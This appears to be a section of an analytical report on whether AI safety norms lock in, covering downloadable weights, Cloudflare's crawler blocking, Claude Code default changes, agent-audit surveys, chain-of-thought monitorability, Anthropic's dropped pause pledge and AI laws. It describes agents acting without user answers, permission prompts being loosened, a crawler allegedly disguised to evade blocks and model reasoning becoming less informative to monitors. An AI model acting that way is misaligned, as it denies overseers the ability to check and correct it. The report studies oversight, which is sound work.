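Norms are hardest to change from the centre in downloadable models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer cannot update or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It can take down its own download page, but other people may have posted the files elsewhere. If it decides that its model should refuse certain requests, it can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

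The developer of a downloadable AI model can steer new installs, but with less control than the lock-in model assumes, because newcomers can still download the old version. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the AI model and change the behaviour it shipped with. Older lock-in models, which assume many independent adopters, should therefore work best for norms about how people configure or supervise downloadable AI models. These norms can lock in, or fail to, without any developer being able to intervene.

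If a few companies host a downloadable model for most of its users, those companies can change a default even though the original developer cannot.

### Cloudflare and the crawlers

Cloudflare, which sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks, shows how much an intermediary can do. It handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. AI companies use programs called crawlers to gather training data and answers from the web, and for years websites let them in by default unless the operator objected. Operators usually objected through robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid, but compliance is voluntary.

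In September 2024 Cloudflare gave its customers a one-click way to block AI crawlers, and more than a million of them used it. Since 1 July 2025 it has asked anyone who signs up a new domain whether to allow AI crawlers, and it blocks the crawlers by default.

Cloudflare's new default affected many crawlers and websites, although the company developed neither. It could enforce the default because a crawler has to pass through Cloudflare's network to reach the site, whereas a crawler can ignore a robots.txt file.

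By the arithmetic above, Cloudflare's default should not be enough to change the norm for the whole web. It steers only a fifth of new sites, well short of half, and leaves existing sites to choose for themselves. If all other sites let crawlers in, blocking would level off at no more than 20 per cent. But a million customers had turned on blocking before it became the default, which shows that many operators had not locked in to open access. They preferred to block, and most of their gain did not depend on how many others blocked. The default mainly added operators who had no strong view.

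Blocking may still have some increasing returns, becoming more valuable as it spreads. An AI company can ignore one newspaper that refuses its crawler, but it has a reason to negotiate if a large share of the web refuses. An intermediary that adds many sites at once could therefore matter more than its share suggests. Cloudflare seemed to be counting on this, since along with the new default it started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for access.

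The default also works only on crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round such blocks, which Perplexity disputed. A hosting company that required logins on tool servers by default could face a similar problem. Operators who found logins a nuisance could move to another host, and the company would then change its own customers' servers without changing the norm.

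### Loosening as well as tightening

Cloudflare used its position to restrict access, but the mechanism doesn't favour restriction. A central party that can move a group off a careless norm can also move it off a careful one. In the worked example, suppose all 100 servers already require logins and a developer wants to open them. Switching 48 ends the lock-in on logins and switching 54 tips the market to open access, almost the same numbers as before.

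A small example is a July 2026 change to Claude Code, an agent that sometimes stops to ask its user which of several options to take. Alders (2026), a software developer, reports in *Claude Code* that the version released on 1 July added a 60-second timer, after which the agent could carry on without an answer. Users received the change in an ordinary update, and Alders writes that Anthropic updated the documentation only afterwards. Two version numbers later, Anthropic announced that the agent would wait for an answer unless the user turned the timer on.

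The same company loosened a default and tightened it again within a few releases. Both changes reached many users, most of whom had probably not heard of either. Surveys of users before and after the episode would have shown no change, but one taken during it might have suggested that a new norm had taken hold.

The changelog for November 2026 records a quicker reversal. On 3 November Anthropic added a check that asked users before a web or shell command sent their account's email address over the network. On 9 November it removed the question so that scheduled jobs would no longer stop at the prompt, and narrowed the check to refuse only one kind of command. The same release let "mods", plugins that alter how Claude Code works, act without a permission prompt even if the user had written a rule requiring one. Rules that forbid an action outright still applied.

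That last change also shows a limit of pinned settings. A pin holds only as long as the developer's software applies it, and the developer can change that software. An organisation that depends on a rule would have to read the release notes to find out that the rule's meaning had changed, and the November notes contain dozens of entries per release.

Which way a developer changes a norm probably depends on what it gains. Fewer prompts can mean more revenue, but a public accident can damage the company's reputation, as the flattering version of GPT-4o briefly damaged OpenAI's. Anthropic had both reasons to replace prompts with a classifier that interrupts less and, in its tests, catches more. Where a safety measure costs the developer money and users would not notice its absence, fear of an accident is the only reason left to keep it. A forecaster predicting how long one company's default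 will last would learn more from the company's incentives, its recent releases and its record of giving way to complaints than from the number of people who follow the default.

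## Do the same forces hold monitoring practices in place?

Monitoring covers three practices that face different pressures. Operators log and review what their agents do, developers keep a model's written reasoning informative enough to check, and developers publish safety commitments that outsiders can hold them to. Lock-in models fitted permission prompts badly because one user's setting hardly affects another's. Monitoring affects other people more, because outsiders benefit from it and competitors can save money by skipping it.

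Let $g(s)$ be what an operator or developer gains by adopting a practice when a share $s$ of the others has adopted it. If $g$ starts below zero and rises above it as more adopt, the practice has a tipping point, and an early lead can decide the outcome. If $g$ is the same and positive at every $s$, everyone adopts regardless of what others do. In a social dilemma, $g$ is below zero at every $s$, although all would be better off if all adopted. In that case $g$ may also fall as $s$ rises, because each one can rely on the checks that others make.

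### What operators can see

In October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70 per cent of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, while only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent took. The figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, published by the security company Illumio (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

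A company that now lets an agent reset passwords without asking, but still requires a signature before the agent deletes a database, counts towards the 70 per cent. The same company could truthfully say that it requires human approval. This may be why a survey by the software company Riverbed in the same month found that 77 per cent of organisations do, according to the headline of Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026). The Illumio question also relies on respondents' memory of how things worked a year earlier.

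At least 21 per cent of organisations (70 minus 49) must have handed over decisions without being able to audit everything their agents do. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 36 per cent.

Other surveys cover related abilities, and their results depend heavily on how demanding the question is. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 47 per cent of organisations cannot reliably list all their agents. The consultancy Deloitte asked about mature governance of agents, including real-time monitoring and audit trails. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* reports that the survey covered 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries.

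| What the organisation says it has | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 84% | Zorz |
| A reliable list of all its agents | About 53% | SecureWorld |
| The ability to see and audit every agent action | 49% | Zorz |
| A mature model for governing agents | 21% | GRC Report |

A forecaster could therefore describe audit trails as nearly universal or as rare, depending on the survey. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds a figure from Palo Alto Networks, which, like Illumio, sells security products. Such companies have an interest in asking questions that reveal a lack of control. None of these figures comes from repeating a question over time, so they cannot show whether audit trails are becoming more common.

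They also don't show whether anybody reads the logs. A Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million came closer to answering that question. According to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half said that their AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The share ranged from 54% for tools that write text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. Of those surveyed, 45% believed that their staff used AI output without checking it.

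Logging and reviewing may therefore develop differently. A developer can turn on logging for every customer with an update, but it cannot make anyone read the logs, just as it could not make users read permission prompts.

### Why operators might not review

Suppose each of 100 operators gains 2 from reviewing its agents' logs, by finding its own faults, and spends 3 on storage and staff time. Each operator's reviewing is also worth 0.1 to every other operator, because it traces incidents in tools they all use. If everyone reviews, each gets 2 − 3 + 9.9 = 8.9, compared with 0 if nobody does. But an operator that stops while the others carry on gets 9.9. Because $g = -1$ whatever the others do, this is a social dilemma, and reviewing would not last even if many operators did it early on.

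Two changes would alter this. If agents caused more trouble and the private benefit of reviewing rose from 2 to 4, $g$ would be +1 at every $s$, and everyone would review without any pressure from others. Alternatively, customers might come to expect audit trails. Suppose an operator without one loses 4 if all its competitors have one, and proportionally less if fewer do. Then

$$g(s) = 2 - 3 + 4s,$$

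which is positive once more than a quarter of the others review. Reviewing would then have a tipping point, and an early lead could lock it in.

The surveys offer some evidence for the dilemma. A study by Economist Enterprise, supported by the data security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers whose companies run agents in live systems. According to a write-up carried by the Australian news agency AAP, which attributes the result to competitive pressure, 90 per cent said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87 per cent said that AI projects need faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91 per cent of that group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to be more effective. These answers are consistent with a social dilemma, but managers who simply want better tools would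 give them too.

Private benefit seems not to have been enough so far to get organisations to monitor AI fully. In Illumio's survey, 76 per cent of organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about half still could not audit every action. Those without full auditing may be slow to respond, or may have judged the problems too small to justify the expense.

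A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on competitors, is that firms put off tightening their own rules. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow the agent has made useful. Companies plan to tighten the rules once they understand the agent better, he said, "but that day rarely comes." In Illumio's survey, 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. This resembles David's third condition, investments that are hard to reverse, but inside a single firm.

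The people who approve agents may also not be responsible for security. SecureWorld reports that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5 per cent of agent deployments, while security chiefs have that authority in only 15.8 per cent of organisations.

These explanations predict different responses to the same remedy. If habit within firms is the obstacle, cheaper review tools and better default settings should spread reviewing quickly. If competition is the obstacle, operators will adopt the tools only if the savings change the sign of $g$. Otherwise they will review only while an insurer or regulator requires everyone to.

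### Keeping a model's reasoning informative

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read this "chain of thought" and may notice a problem before the action appears in any log. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They asked developers to measure how well others can monitor a model through its reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They acknowledged that such monitoring is imperfect.

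The paper's 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so people at competing companies agreed on what the norm should be. But the paper doesn't bind their employers.

Ordinary training decisions can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning during training, which made that reasoning a less complete record of what the model did.

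A developer gets almost the same direct benefit from monitoring whether or not its rivals adopt it, because it can read its own model's reasoning either way. Wider adoption adds a small benefit, since developers could share tests, and an operator running models from several companies could use one monitor for all of them. Rivals have a larger effect through competition. If informative reasoning makes a model slower or weaker, a developer that keeps it loses customers to one that doesn't.

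Suppose there are two developers. Keeping reasoning informative is worth 3 to the developer that does it, because it catches problems, and 4 to its rival, because an accident at either company would damage both. If the practice costs 1, each developer will keep it whatever the other does. If it costs 5, each gets 2 when both keep it and 0 when both drop it, but a developer that drops it alone gets 4 and leaves the other with −2, so both drop it. However many developers adopted the norm earlier, its survival here depends on the cost.

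Monitoring models' written reasoning may be getting harder to sustain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models have become more capable without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of the practice. But the paper also found that training directly for informative reasoning improved monitorability, both in models that had lost some of it and in models that had not. If the result holds up, a developer that has let the practice slip could restore it in a later model, so the loss would not be an absorbing state like the ones in Arthur's model. It is still unclear how well the gains survive further training.

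Each developer therefore decides again with every model it trains whether to follow the norm, and it matters little how many other companies follow it or how long they have done so. Users are unlikely to defend the norm, because few would notice if a model's reasoning became less informative.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Published safety commitments seemed to be locking in as a norm. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and listed the safeguards Anthropic would need before crossing each one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

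OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of spread, which it called a "race to the top". A forecaster counting adopters in January 2026 would have seen that the norm had gained some and lost none in more than two years.

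On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge from version 3.0 of the policy. The company gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high, which gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
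- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had expected them to require safeguards as the dangers became clearer, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Some safeguards were out of reach for one company.** Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

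Competition connects these reasons. As Williams and Freund summarise the company's argument, if a developer pauses while others carry on, it falls behind, loses its ability to do safety research, and leaves less responsible companies in the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

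This argument fits two different games. Suppose two developers each get 8 if both pause at a dangerous threshold and 5 if both continue, while one that pauses alone gets 2. Neither will pause alone, since its payoff would fall from 5 to 2. The games differ in what a developer gets by continuing while its rival pauses. If it gets 10, it will break any joint pause that isn't enforced. If it gets 6, a joint pause is stable once both expect it, as in the stag hunt. Even then, continuing is risk-dominant, because a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or continue expects 5.5 from continuing and 5 from pausing.

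Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not match them. The new one starts lower, and Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the old policy, all would start with strong safeguards and none would have a reason to weaken them, whereas under the new one all would start lower and wait for others to move first, like Farrell and Saloner's penguins at the edge of the ice. However, Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place and promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's more effective ones at comparable cost.

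Critics replied that a company cannot treat a promise this way and expect people to believe the next one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The question matters because a joint pause depends on what each developer expects of the others. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them. If they do, the norm would erode through the same copying that spread it. They add that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

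They nevertheless came to accept the change after first disliking it. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they note that the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. The pledge may therefore have been weaker than it looked, so its end is better evidence about written promises than about what companies do at a dangerous threshold. The new policy doesn't forbid Anthropic from pausing.

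The practice of publishing a framework survived. Anthropic now also promises to publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company can easily revise the details. Its own list of versions includes 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all issued between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

Anyone who checked the conditions of lock-in models, as well as counting adopters, could have predicted this split. A company gives up little by keeping a published document, which may even become more valuable as investors and lawmakers come to expect one. But the closer its rivals get, the more a company loses by keeping a promise to stop. Twelve companies had similar documents, but that didn't reduce what any of them would lose by pausing.

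### Entrenchment by law

Enforcement can keep a practice in place when an early lead cannot, because it changes every company's incentives at once. Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the requirements in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the audits in the Illinois law.

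| | What it fixes | Who can amend it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | The state's legislature and governor | Mostly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with revenue above $500 million | The state's legislature and governor | Mostly disclosure |
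| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar rules, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | The state's legislature and governor | Disclosure, and one fixed practice: the audit |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The companies themselves | A voluntary promise |

The state laws require developers to have a framework but let them decide most of its content. The month after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties. SB 53 therefore makes it harder for a company to abandon or change its framework quietly, but not to weaken it openly.

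The Illinois audit goes further because developers must complete one every year. But if the auditors measure a company against the framework it wrote for itself, the company can still lower the standard by rewriting the framework. All three laws apply only to large developers, so they don't require other companies to log or review what their agents do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves open the possibility that governments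 will later write the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six companies added in December. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have held a meeting of its independent board committee by then. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

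The accord partly addresses Anthropic's objection to acting alone, because the six companies made the same promise together. But any of them can leave, and other companies have promised nothing. An auditor's contract and a standing team are harder to undo than a sentence in a policy, so they might outlast the promise that led to them.

The laws may have locked in one early choice, the use of a published plan as the form of commitment. Anthropic, like Williams and Freund, says that voluntary frameworks such as the RSP informed the laws in California and New York and the European Union's rules. Legislatures now require a document format that one company introduced in 2023, and changing it takes a vote in each place. Lawmakers may also have chosen the format on its merits, since a published plan is an obvious thing to ask for. But it was the easiest to require, because a dozen companies already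 used it.

A central authority can revise even a law. A White House framework that would override state AI laws was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies. If Congress enacted it, the requirements of all three states could end at once. Companies would then publish their own frameworks only if they still gained from doing so.
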